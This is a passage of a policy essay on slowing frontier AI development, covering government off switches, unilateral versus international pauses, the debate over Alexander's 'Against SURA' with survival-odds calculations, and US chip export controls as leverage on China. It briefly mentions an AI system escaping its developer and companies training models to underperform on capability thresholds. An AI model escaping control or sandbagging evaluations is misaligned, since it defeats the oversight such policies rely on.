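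Governments could use the switch to respond to an emergency such as an AI system escaping its developer, to pause development for months or years, or to maintain a moratorium for decades. Barnett and Scher suggest that the simplest version might cover only the United States.

An off switch can also fail. A false alarm would be expensive, and the two researchers write that "humanity loses" if governments press it too late. Governments also won't be able to build one indefinitely, because doing so depends on control over chips. That control will weaken as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs and as other countries learn to make their own. If a developer openly releases a sufficiently capable model, an off switch may no longer be feasible.

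Some people who do not want a halt also recommend preparing early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) call for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building their capacity to regulate. Their proposals include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They say taxpayers would bear most of the costs and the measures would barely slow innovation. They argue that institutions take a long time to build, so governments that wait for unmistakable evidence will probably be too late.

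IFP's list of 23 preparatory measures includes at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. One of IFP's criteria was that measures should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. The failed-moratorium argument would apply much less to a policy that met this criterion. But preparatory measures can meet it more easily than restrictions can, and a government that has prepared thoroughly may still hesitate to act.

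### Starting at home or abroad

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, before either has serious domestic regulation, and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a set of suggestions for further research published the day after the scenario, lists a "Domestic-first Plan A" among the alternatives that might be as good. By August, Lifland and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the scenario, thought it might be better in practice to start domestically and then expand to an international agreement.

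One reason is that the US government needs nobody else's consent, although some measures might require an act of Congress. Lifland and colleagues think the government could start immediately with a crude rule that companies must use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve their models. It could later relax this to, say, 70% for customers, 25% for safety research that companies have to publish, and 5% for improving capabilities.

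China might follow with its own rules. If it didn't, American regulators and auditors would at least gain experience they could use in a later treaty. A treaty based on working laws in both countries would also probably survive a change of leader better than a bargain between two presidents.

Slowing down could increase the American lead over China. US companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China may soon steal whatever they build in a hurry. If they improved their security while slowing development, they might be further ahead when AI reaches superhuman levels. This works only if security improves during the slowdown, and a company under less pressure to release models may also feel less pressure to protect them.

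By the same estimate, domestic pacing would still gain only about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Anyone who thinks safety will take that long will eventually need the agreement, and there is a case for seeking it before using up any of the lead. IFP, for example, wants to extend the lead partly because it gives the United States leverage over foreign competitors. But negotiations are slow. The AI Futures team's median estimates for when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030, so a deal in 2029 might come after the point when they most want to slow down.

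### Does an early pause help the talks?

Amodei's rejection of a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" may not be absolute. Early in December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China, but that he warned against the United States delaying alone. This does not obviously fit with "undesirable", though he seems to object most firmly to a pause by one side.

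The AI Futures Project now wants a unilateral pause as a first step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing to superintelligence, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Barnett and Scher suggested something similar in 2025. They thought a domestic halt might make an agreement more likely because a government would be unlikely to send such a signal unless it meant it.

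The two sides also differ on how much time safety work needs. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Each proposed first step therefore depends on a different assumption about the American lead.

| First step | What has to be true of the US lead |
|---|---|
| An international deal, as in *AI 2040* | It survives the talks while development continues, or the deal doesn't depend on it |
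| Domestic pacing, as Lifland and colleagues propose | It is large enough to slow down for up to about a year, because China relies on American work |
| An immediate pause, as Lifland proposes | It lasts long enough to find out whether China will agree, and Washington can tell when it is running out |
| Speed limits without a pause, as Amodei proposes | It is larger than the time the limits cost, and ideally covers the year or two he wants for safety |

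Four to eight months is not enough for the last of these. Amodei needs something closer to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, so his plan to slow down at home depends heavily on measures to hold China back.

Amodei proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Lifland estimates from a model that such a rule, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their current speed, that delay would use up most of a four-to-eight-month lead but only a modest part of a two-year one. Anthropic's voluntary steps use up far less. In the same model, the company's experimental 14-day wait would cause a delay of about four weeks if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. Its six-week delay in pretraining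 (the first and largest stage of training a model) would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These steps are possible with a small lead mainly because they do not slow development much.

Lifland's immediate pause has a different weakness. China would narrow the American lead every month that American developers paused, so it would have a reason to prolong the talks whether or not it meant to sign. The option to resume limits the damage only if Washington notices in time that its lead is shrinking, and how to measure the lead is one of Barnett and Scher's open research questions. That option also makes the pause less reassuring to China than a binding promise would be. A pause with a fixed end date might be a reasonable compromise, because it would limit what China could gain by stalling.

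All these calculations use a single number for the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a reply to Amodei, asks on which capabilities a country would lead, by how much and for how long, and why models should count for more than manufacturing, energy or engineering talent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China can accept being one or two years behind on models because it expects to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If so, its government has less reason to use an American pause to rush to the frontier. But a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence may also see little reason to sign a treaty against it.

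### When time runs out before the switch

The case for starting with a flexible route depends on t, the chance that people will switch in time. They first have to notice that they need to switch, which Lifland and colleagues expect to be a problem. Suppose governments plan to start pacing once AI has fully automated software engineering. By the time everyone agrees that this has happened, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, or a new government may have dropped the plan. Even after people recognize the need to switch, someone still has to build the inspection system and negotiate its use, while AI research may be speeding up.

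Members of the AI Futures team disagree about t. In August, some thought aggressive pacing should begin immediately, while others expected it to do little or no net good that early, partly because they disagreed about how soon AI would automate software engineering. They all wanted to try a moderate version straight away so that governments and companies could learn how to do it. In the invented example, cooperation would be the wrong first step if the chance of switching in time were 10%, but the right one if it were 60%, even if a late halt worked less well. Governments can raise t, although nobody can measure it.

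The most direct approach is to start with the slow jobs. A government can write a rule for computing power in weeks if it has to, but it cannot train inspectors or test verification equipment that fast. This work is also useful for several routes, so people can sensibly start with it even if they disagree about where they will end up. Simply waiting for more evidence reduces flexibility every month.

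Governments could also decide in advance what would make them switch routes. The Convergence researchers suggest a moratorium that takes effect when AI reaches agreed levels of capability, such as being able to fully replace human scientists. IFP proposes thresholds for automated AI research, above which companies would have an incentive to move people and computing power to safer work. That would leave less to argue about in a crisis, though companies could still dispute whether a model had reached the threshold, or train it to do badly on the test. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch that kind of cheating.

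Short timelines weaken the case for cooperation, but they do not automatically favour a national race. The Convergence researchers reason that a country has less to lose by speeding up when advanced AI is already close. But a government that races and then discovers that alignment is hard will have very little time to win back the trust it needs for a halt. A government would have to be fairly sure that alignment is manageable before it started racing, and the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei suggests that nobody can be fairly sure of that yet.

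## Working for a global pause while preparing for its failure

Many people who want a global pause do not expect governments to agree on one in time, so they also need a backup plan. The best-known plan is for safety-minded companies to stay ahead of their rivals and use their lead to do alignment research just before AI becomes too dangerous to control. In late 2026, a fierce argument began over whether some campaigning for a pause destroys this backup plan.

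Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacked a set of demands he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under these demands, safety-minded companies should stop building frontier AI even if their rivals carry on. Safety-minded employees should resign from those companies, whether they work on capabilities or alignment. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for others. Alexander objects that these demands include no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

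He supports a global pause and hopes it would last for decades. He calls the pause Plan A and the backup Plan C, but he uses both labels more broadly than the AI Futures Project does.

In Alexander's version of the backup, the leading safety-minded companies agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival. The pause could last six months if a single company leads by that much, or two months if two companies share a two-month lead. They use the time for alignment research and release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before the rival catches up. Waiting that long lets AI systems just short of superintelligence help with the research. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if there is no global pause.

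### Alexander's argument

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander but sets out his reasoning in a form meant to be fair to him. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. A global pause offers the best chance of survival, but it probably won't happen.
2. A large part of humanity's total chance of survival therefore depends on the backup.
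3. The backup works only if safety-minded companies are ahead, have good alignment teams and are willing to spend their lead.
4. A company that stops alone gives up its lead, and employees who resign take their skills with them.
5. Stopping and resigning add little or nothing to the chance of a pause, and may even reduce it.

If all five are true, the demands give up a good part of the chance of survival in return for almost nothing.

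The economics writer Decker (2026) defends the fourth premise in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that precautions such as extra monitoring during training take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would make this a poor time to give up a lead. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says it had no influence on his views.

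Mowshowitz accepts the first two premises and calls them Alexander's strongest point, but he disputes the last two. The backup plan would suffer if every careful company and employee obeyed the demands, but he thinks a reasonable amount of pressure to stop probably helps both plans. So even if Alexander is right that full compliance would hurt the backup plan, he could be wrong that one more resignation would.

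The fifth premise is the hardest to check. A company that gave up billions of dollars to stop would show politicians that its warnings were sincere. But demands for one-sided halts could make a global pause harder to explain. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue from earlier in 2026, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. If people already confuse the two proposals, a loud campaign for the one-sided version won't make the difference clearer.

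Some campaigners for a pause don't rely on individual companies stopping on their own. A 2024 version of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argued that no single company or country could be expected to pause, given the profits and power at stake, so the pause had to be international.

### What each plan needs

Alexander lists what helps each plan. The right-hand column of the table adds how each item probably affects the other one.

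| What helps | Which plan | Effect on the other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | Pause | Roughly neutral; helps if the public presses companies to spend their lead |
| Politicians who understand the risk | Pause | Shared: companies may need legal permission to pause together |
| Verification technology | Pause | Shared: companies that pause together have to check on each other |
| Companies that take alignment seriously | Backup | Shared: their executives can argue for a pause |
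| Strong alignment teams | Backup | Shared: a pause is worth more if researchers can use the time |
| Willingness to spend a lead | Backup | Roughly neutral |
| The largest possible lead | Backup | Conflict: faster development leaves less time to negotiate |

The two plans clearly conflict only over the lead, so they are more compatible than the tone of the argument suggests. They do compete for money and staff. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, privately debated how to divide these resources, revised their statements in response to each other, and ended much closer together than they began.

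Verification is the clearest example of work that helps one plan without setting the other back much. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group concluded that a pause could feasibly last at least ten years if world leaders wanted one and needed only to be confident that others were pausing too, or that inspectors would catch cheats reasonably quickly. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that run approved models well but are impractical for training, even if stolen. Most or all of the older chips would gradually go out of use.

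Designing such chips does not weaken the backup. If governments replaced the old chips, neither careful companies nor their rivals could train new frontier models, so the backup would be unavailable for a while but also less urgent.

PauseAI also proposes a halt in the supply chain. It argues that any one of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could pause the whole industry, because Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. That is an exaggeration, since existing chips would keep working. But if one of these companies halted alone, nobody could quickly take its place, whereas an AI developer has several close rivals that could.

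### How much must the chance of a pause rise?

Let p be the chance of a global pause, A the chance of survival with a pause, and B the chance of survival under the backup. The overall chance of survival is

pA + (1 − p)B.

If a campaign lowers B by an amount d, it breaks even only if it raises p by

(1 − p)d / (A − B + d).

Eli Lifland's estimates for an international slowdown and for a leading company that spends part of its lead on safety give starting values of 72% for A and 40% for B. If the chance of a pause is 10%, the overall chance of survival is 43.2%, and 36 of those percentage points, or five-sixths of the total, come from the backup.

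Suppose that careful companies stop alone, many of their alignment researchers resign, and the backup's odds fall from 40% to 30%. To make up for this, the chance of a pause would have to rise from 10% to about 31%. Even a one-point drop in the backup's odds would require the chance of a pause to rise by nearly three points. On these figures Alexander has a strong case, because one company's halt seems unlikely to triple the chance of an international agreement.

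The result depends heavily on how good the backup was before the campaign. In every row below, the campaign destroys a quarter of the backup's value, the chance of a pause starts at 10%, and the chance of survival with a pause is 72%.

| Backup's odds before the campaign | Backup's odds after it | Rise needed in the chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 50 points |
| 40% | 30% | 21 points |
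| 20% | 15% | 8 points |
| 4% | 3% | 1.3 points |

Two people could agree on everything the campaign would do and still disagree about whether to run it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, belongs near the bottom of the table. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) reports an August 2026 debate in which he said he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, signalled strong disagreement. For someone with Yudkowsky's view, a small rise in the chance of a pause is worth almost any damage to the backup.

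The value of the pause matters too. Some people fear that a pause would never end, so they would count it as only a partial success. If they put A at 50% instead of 72%, the rise needed in the second row more than doubles, to 45 points. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers that fear badly misplaced and compares it to a person on fire refusing to let others put out the flames in case they never get warm again. People are unlikely to forget about a technology this useful, but a government that gained power from the pause might have its own reasons to extend it.

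These calculations leave out any time gained when careful companies stop. If their work makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, stopping also gives diplomats more time, and the effect of that extra time should count as part of the rise in p.

### Would companies spend their lead?

The backup is useful only if there is a lead to use up. CA23 (2026) writes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to pause there for alignment research before building superintelligence. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead at that point to be less than a month. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of four to eight months is for the American lead over China, but Alexander's plan depends on the lead over the nearest company that refuses to join the pause, and that company could easily be American.

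A lead of a few weeks is bad for the backup plan, but it also weakens the case against stopping, because the company has little lead to lose. It would still lose access to the newest models for its alignment research and some of its influence over the industry, and both losses would grow the longer it stopped.

Even with a real lead, the company would have to give it up when it was most tempting to keep. Its managers would have to recognise that their system was close to superintelligence and estimate how far behind their rivals were. A rival would reach superintelligence first if they overestimated the gap, and they would cut the safety work short if they underestimated it. Investors and staff would probably be urging them to cut it short anyway.

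The evidence on how Anthropic would behave is mixed. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors will almost certainly be doing that when Anthropic has to decide whether to give up its lead. A published rule stating when the company will stop, with outside evaluators free to report whether it did, would be better evidence than either statement.

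### The Race to the Top

Amodei's main argument for keeping a careful company at the frontier is that it can influence rivals, regulators and the public. Rivals copy its example to compete for staff. It can also publish safety methods for others to use and share detailed analyses of the risks, so that the public and regulators make better decisions. He calls this a "Race to the Top", by which he doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The argument doesn't depend on a pause at the last minute, and he thinks the approach works to some extent even for a company that isn't in front.

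If he is right, a careless rival's AI would also become safer, which would improve the odds of survival even if the backup failed and that rival won. There is some evidence for this effect. In September, the month Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive had made the same pledge. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, and IBTimes UK also reported doubts that the industry would adopt broader measures.

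The drawback of the strategy, as Amodei admits, is that being ahead "also accelerates the field". According to an article in Lawfare, rivals quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up instead of leaving them behind. Lifland and colleagues' estimate that China relies heavily on American work is consistent with this. A careful company may therefore have to develop AI faster just to keep the same lead, using up time that negotiators need.

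The closer a leading AI company's rivals are, the less time it uses up by continuing to develop frontier models. If Anthropic stopped with a lead of less than a month, the frontier would at first move back by less than a month. The longer-term effect might be larger, because rivals would face less competition and have less new work to copy. Amodei says Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall, but outsiders cannot observe how fast the field would have moved without the company.

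### Can a backup become an excuse?

Insurance can make people less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A backup plan for a failed pause might have the same effect on AI companies and governments, because leaders who believe they can survive a race have less reason to make the concessions that would end it.

As Nate Soares of MIRI sees it in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), AI company leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but they continue because they cannot stop the race and believe they can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is not certain what the right choice is in that position, but he argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances.

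Amodei only partly meets that standard. When the head of a leading company calls a halt infeasible, politicians have more reason to think it is. But he has also proposed a law to slow the whole industry, and he reportedly would support a global pause that was verifiable and included China. His scepticism also doesn't show that the backup caused moral hazard, because he has other reasons for rejecting a halt, including the benefits he expects from AI.

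The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much moral hazard would matter. Suppose preparation raises the backup's odds from 30% to 40%. With A at 72%, preparation would be worthwhile even if it cut the chance of a pause from 20% to zero, because overall survival would rise from 38.4% to 40%. But if preparation only raises the backup's odds from 3% to 4%, it lowers overall survival if the chance of a pause falls from 20% to below about 18.8%. The fear of moral hazard is therefore much more reasonable for people who expect the backup to fail.

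Some critics object to the backup on principle. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that it amounts to racing because "we are the good guys", and is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, judges a policy by what would happen if everyone adopted it, a standard he learned partly from Alexander's essays. Careless developers can also believe they are the good guys, and if every developer raced for that reason, they would all speed up.

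Alexander replied that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among careful companies. If both efforts fail, he does not think the better side has to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his argument that people can hate war without asking Ukraine to lay down its arms, and can want nuclear disarmament without asking one country to disarm alone.

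Pace suggests a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the citizens' militia.

Ukraine's army protects people from a danger it did not create, whereas the militia adds to the danger it claims to guard against. Which comparison is better depends largely on how much safer superintelligence would be in careful hands, the same uncertainty as in the table. Pace's example also includes a government strong enough to stop both groups. Companies within a single country are under such a government, so the militia's excuse is a poor one for them. No government has that power over both the United States and China, so Alexander's examples fit better there.

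### A pause that a company can end

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander rejected only a weak version of unilateral stopping. Irving, who has worked at several AI labs and at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a conditional halt. A frontier company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. It would define the halt to suit its own teams, then gradually adapt the definition so that other companies and countries could join. Staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If nobody followed, the company would resume training.

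This proposal avoids most of the damage in Alexander's fourth premise. The company keeps its researchers and income, and loses only whatever lead it uses up while waiting. If the backup's odds fell from 40% to 39%, a rise of less than three points in the chance of a pause would offset the loss. That is much more plausible than the 21-point rise needed to offset a ten-point loss. The proposal also shows that someone can favour a company stopping on its own without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment.

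Alexander might still prefer to save that part of the lead for later, when more capable AI could help with the research. A company only weeks ahead also could not wait long for an answer. Governments are unlikely to negotiate anything in a month, so the halt would mainly test whether other companies would join.

A conditional promise may be no easier to obtain than an unconditional one. Irving points out that it requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, which companies seldom do. The same objection applies to the backup, since a company would have to stop based on guesses about its rivals and its own AI.

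In 2023, the researcher David Manheim wrote that a single company's halt was "not credible without assurances". Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, thought this was too strong. He considered a voluntary moratorium obviously worthwhile, although it would not noticeably improve humanity's chances of survival on its own. Irving's version addresses part of Manheim's worry, because the company would say in advance what it will do if nobody joins.

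### Resigning or staying

The effect of an employee quitting depends largely on the job and the company. An alignment researcher who leaves a careful company takes away alignment work that the backup plan needs. A capabilities researcher who leaves the same company reduces its lead, but also slows the field slightly. If that researcher leaves a careless company instead, both plans benefit, because the careful companies' lead grows and dangerous AI arrives a little later. These effects are smaller if the employer can easily replace the person who left, and the replacement may care less about safety.

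Mowshowitz thinks that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works, and it can certainly attract attention. In a prominent interview in September, the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. According to Soares, Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. It is unclear whether the resignation changed any politician's mind, and later resignations will probably attract less interest.

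People who stay can also raise the alarm. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July kept their jobs, and the statement made news because of their position, as the headline of Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) shows. Insiders may have to be more careful about what they publish. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's move from the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. He said he was speaking only for himself, but the post discloses that he showed it to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. An outside critic would not have had to consider doing so.

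People can raise public awareness without making either choice. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the commenter rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's video appealed to people's emotions without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would threaten them. Former employees are well placed to explain the threat, and an employee who can do so convincingly may help the pause more by leaving than an equally skilled colleague who would leave quietly.

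## Limiting China's access to chips while seeking an agreement with China

Export controls and an agreement with China are the two routes that people most often say conflict. Amodei wants both. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that worrying about a race and supporting the controls "aren't really opposed". He was worried about the United States and China being evenly matched. The obvious objection is that China won't sign a safety agreement with a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry.

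### What the controls restrict

In October 2022, the United States stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department blocked those a year later. Since then the controls have grown "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The Trump administration later licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than earlier rules had allowed.

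Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or to their foreign subsidiaries.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach it. Frontier developers train models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, unless the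 buyer is American-owned.

The official purpose of the remote access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing.

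### What they cost Chinese developers

Chinese executives have complained about the controls for years. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Liang has also said the restrictions make Chinese companies use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

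The latest figures come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The new rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

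These reports do not separate the rule's effect from other causes. The rule had been in force for only a week, so its harms were still forecasts. One source blamed part of Z.AI's existing delay on better safeguards against distillation, which American companies can introduce without any export control. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, which it says matches models about three or four times its size. If that is true, a shortage of chips sets a developer back less than the number of missing chips would suggest.

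China's alternative is to make its own chips, mainly at Huawei. DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). But serving users is less demanding than training a frontier model, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

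The American lead in computing power depends at least as much on how fast Chinese chip production grows as on American policy. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group, a firm that studies the Chinese economy, compares two policies. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies may rent American computing power through American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, Washington cuts off remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power Rhodium projects the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030.

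| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in both columns. But opponents of the controls, including Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argue that they speed up China's move to its own chips. If strict controls do turn slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. The controls would still have helped earlier, because Rhodium expects strict enforcement to raise the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12. The 2027 gap should therefore matter more to someone who expects superintelligence before 2030.

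That is an extreme case. Rhodium says the Chinese government is already trying to do without American chips, and expects it to keep trying even if American policy remains undecided. If Rhodium is right, most of the push towards self-reliance would have happened without the controls, and loosening them now would not slow Huawei much.

### Do the controls give China a reason to sign?

The best argument for combining the two routes is that controls give the United States something to bargain with. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, so that a mutual deal becomes more attractive.

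An example with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose a deal is worth 45 to China and no deal is worth 50, so China refuses. Controls then reduce the value of no deal by 10, to 40. If the United States promises to lift the controls once China signs, the deal is still worth 45 and China should accept. If the controls will stay either way, they also reduce the value of the deal by 10, to 35, and China still refuses.

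Controls therefore give China a reason to sign an agreement only if the United States is willing to give some of them up. Amodei's "holding the line" would remove that reason if it means keeping the controls whatever China does. In arguing for tighter controls, Anthropic warns that the "window of opportunity to lock in that lead" may soon close. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to keep China permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib think China would reject.

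The United States could relax the controls in stages, for example by licensing more chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. But the offer alone may lead allies to enforce the controls less strictly, if they expect Washington to trade them away, and may lead chip companies to hold on to Chinese customers in the hope that the market will reopen.

The controls can also make the deal less valuable to China by making its leaders doubt that the United States would keep its promises. In the example, China would refuse if this mistrust took more than 5 points off the deal's value, even if signing would end the controls. In general, the controls make signing more attractive only if the harm they would do China without a deal exceeds the value that mistrust takes from the deal. That harm will shrink as Huawei makes more and better chips, but the mistrust may last much longer. If the United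 States wants to use the controls as leverage, it should probably do so early.

### Time to slow down, and chips to count

Chip controls could help even if China never signs an agreement. According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, and controls could extend that lead.

However, a longer lead doesn't necessarily bring an agreement closer. Both governments have to prefer a deal to no deal, and the United States might see less need for one if it felt comfortably ahead. Controls could therefore complement domestic pacing but hinder a treaty, even if they made China more willing to negotiate.

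Controls may also make it easier to count chips. A treaty limiting computing power would need the chip inventory that Plan A and MIRI's off switch both call for, and licensing already requires companies to collect some of that information. Under the November rule, for instance, data centre operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers and whether linked sites together exceed the threshold.

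But controls also give people a reason to hide chips. In November, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and to six other companies in Southeast Asia. A company that obtained chips illegally is unlikely to declare them to treaty inspectors. American sales records also won't cover chips that Huawei makes, and companies may stockpile chips before a new restriction takes effect. An agreement could address some of this with an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a fixed date.

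The loss of foreign supply would matter more. Once China can make enough of its own chips, foreign suppliers can no longer help enforce a limit, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories. A treaty setting such a limit would still be possible, but it would require much more trust from a government that had spent years building those factories to escape American pressure.

### How China has reacted

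The Chinese government condemned the November rule immediately. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" that went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked it to return to "consultation and cooperation".

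These protests are weak evidence of interference, because China would probably have objected whether or not the rule changed its plans. Chinese commentators' expectations may be more informative. In July, Asia Times (2026) found a consensus among them that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese state media and commentators also said that the United States had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may see little reason to make concessions, and a new restriction could look to them like a sign of American weakness.

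A more practical analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the two presidents met in May, noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating most of the work on AI, partly because they already met often. It predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade and make progress on export controls and the governance of AI models.

This somewhat supports the leverage argument, since China presumably wants something on export controls if its scholars expect them to be on the agenda. But trade negotiators could use that leverage for something else. At the September summit, China also promised to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported. If Washington relaxes a chip control in return for coal sales, it cannot use the same concession to get a limit on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce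 urgent AI risks* lists the relationship between the dialogue and the chip controls among the issues the two governments still need to address.

Bauschard raises a more serious danger, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report. It warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before an American advantage became durable. China could see an overwhelming American lead as a threat to its chance to act. Controls are only one cause of such a lead, and China could be just as alarmed if the United States raced ahead without them. Still, anyone who wants a two-year lead should explain why China wouldn't act before the United States achieved it.

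### The talks of 2026

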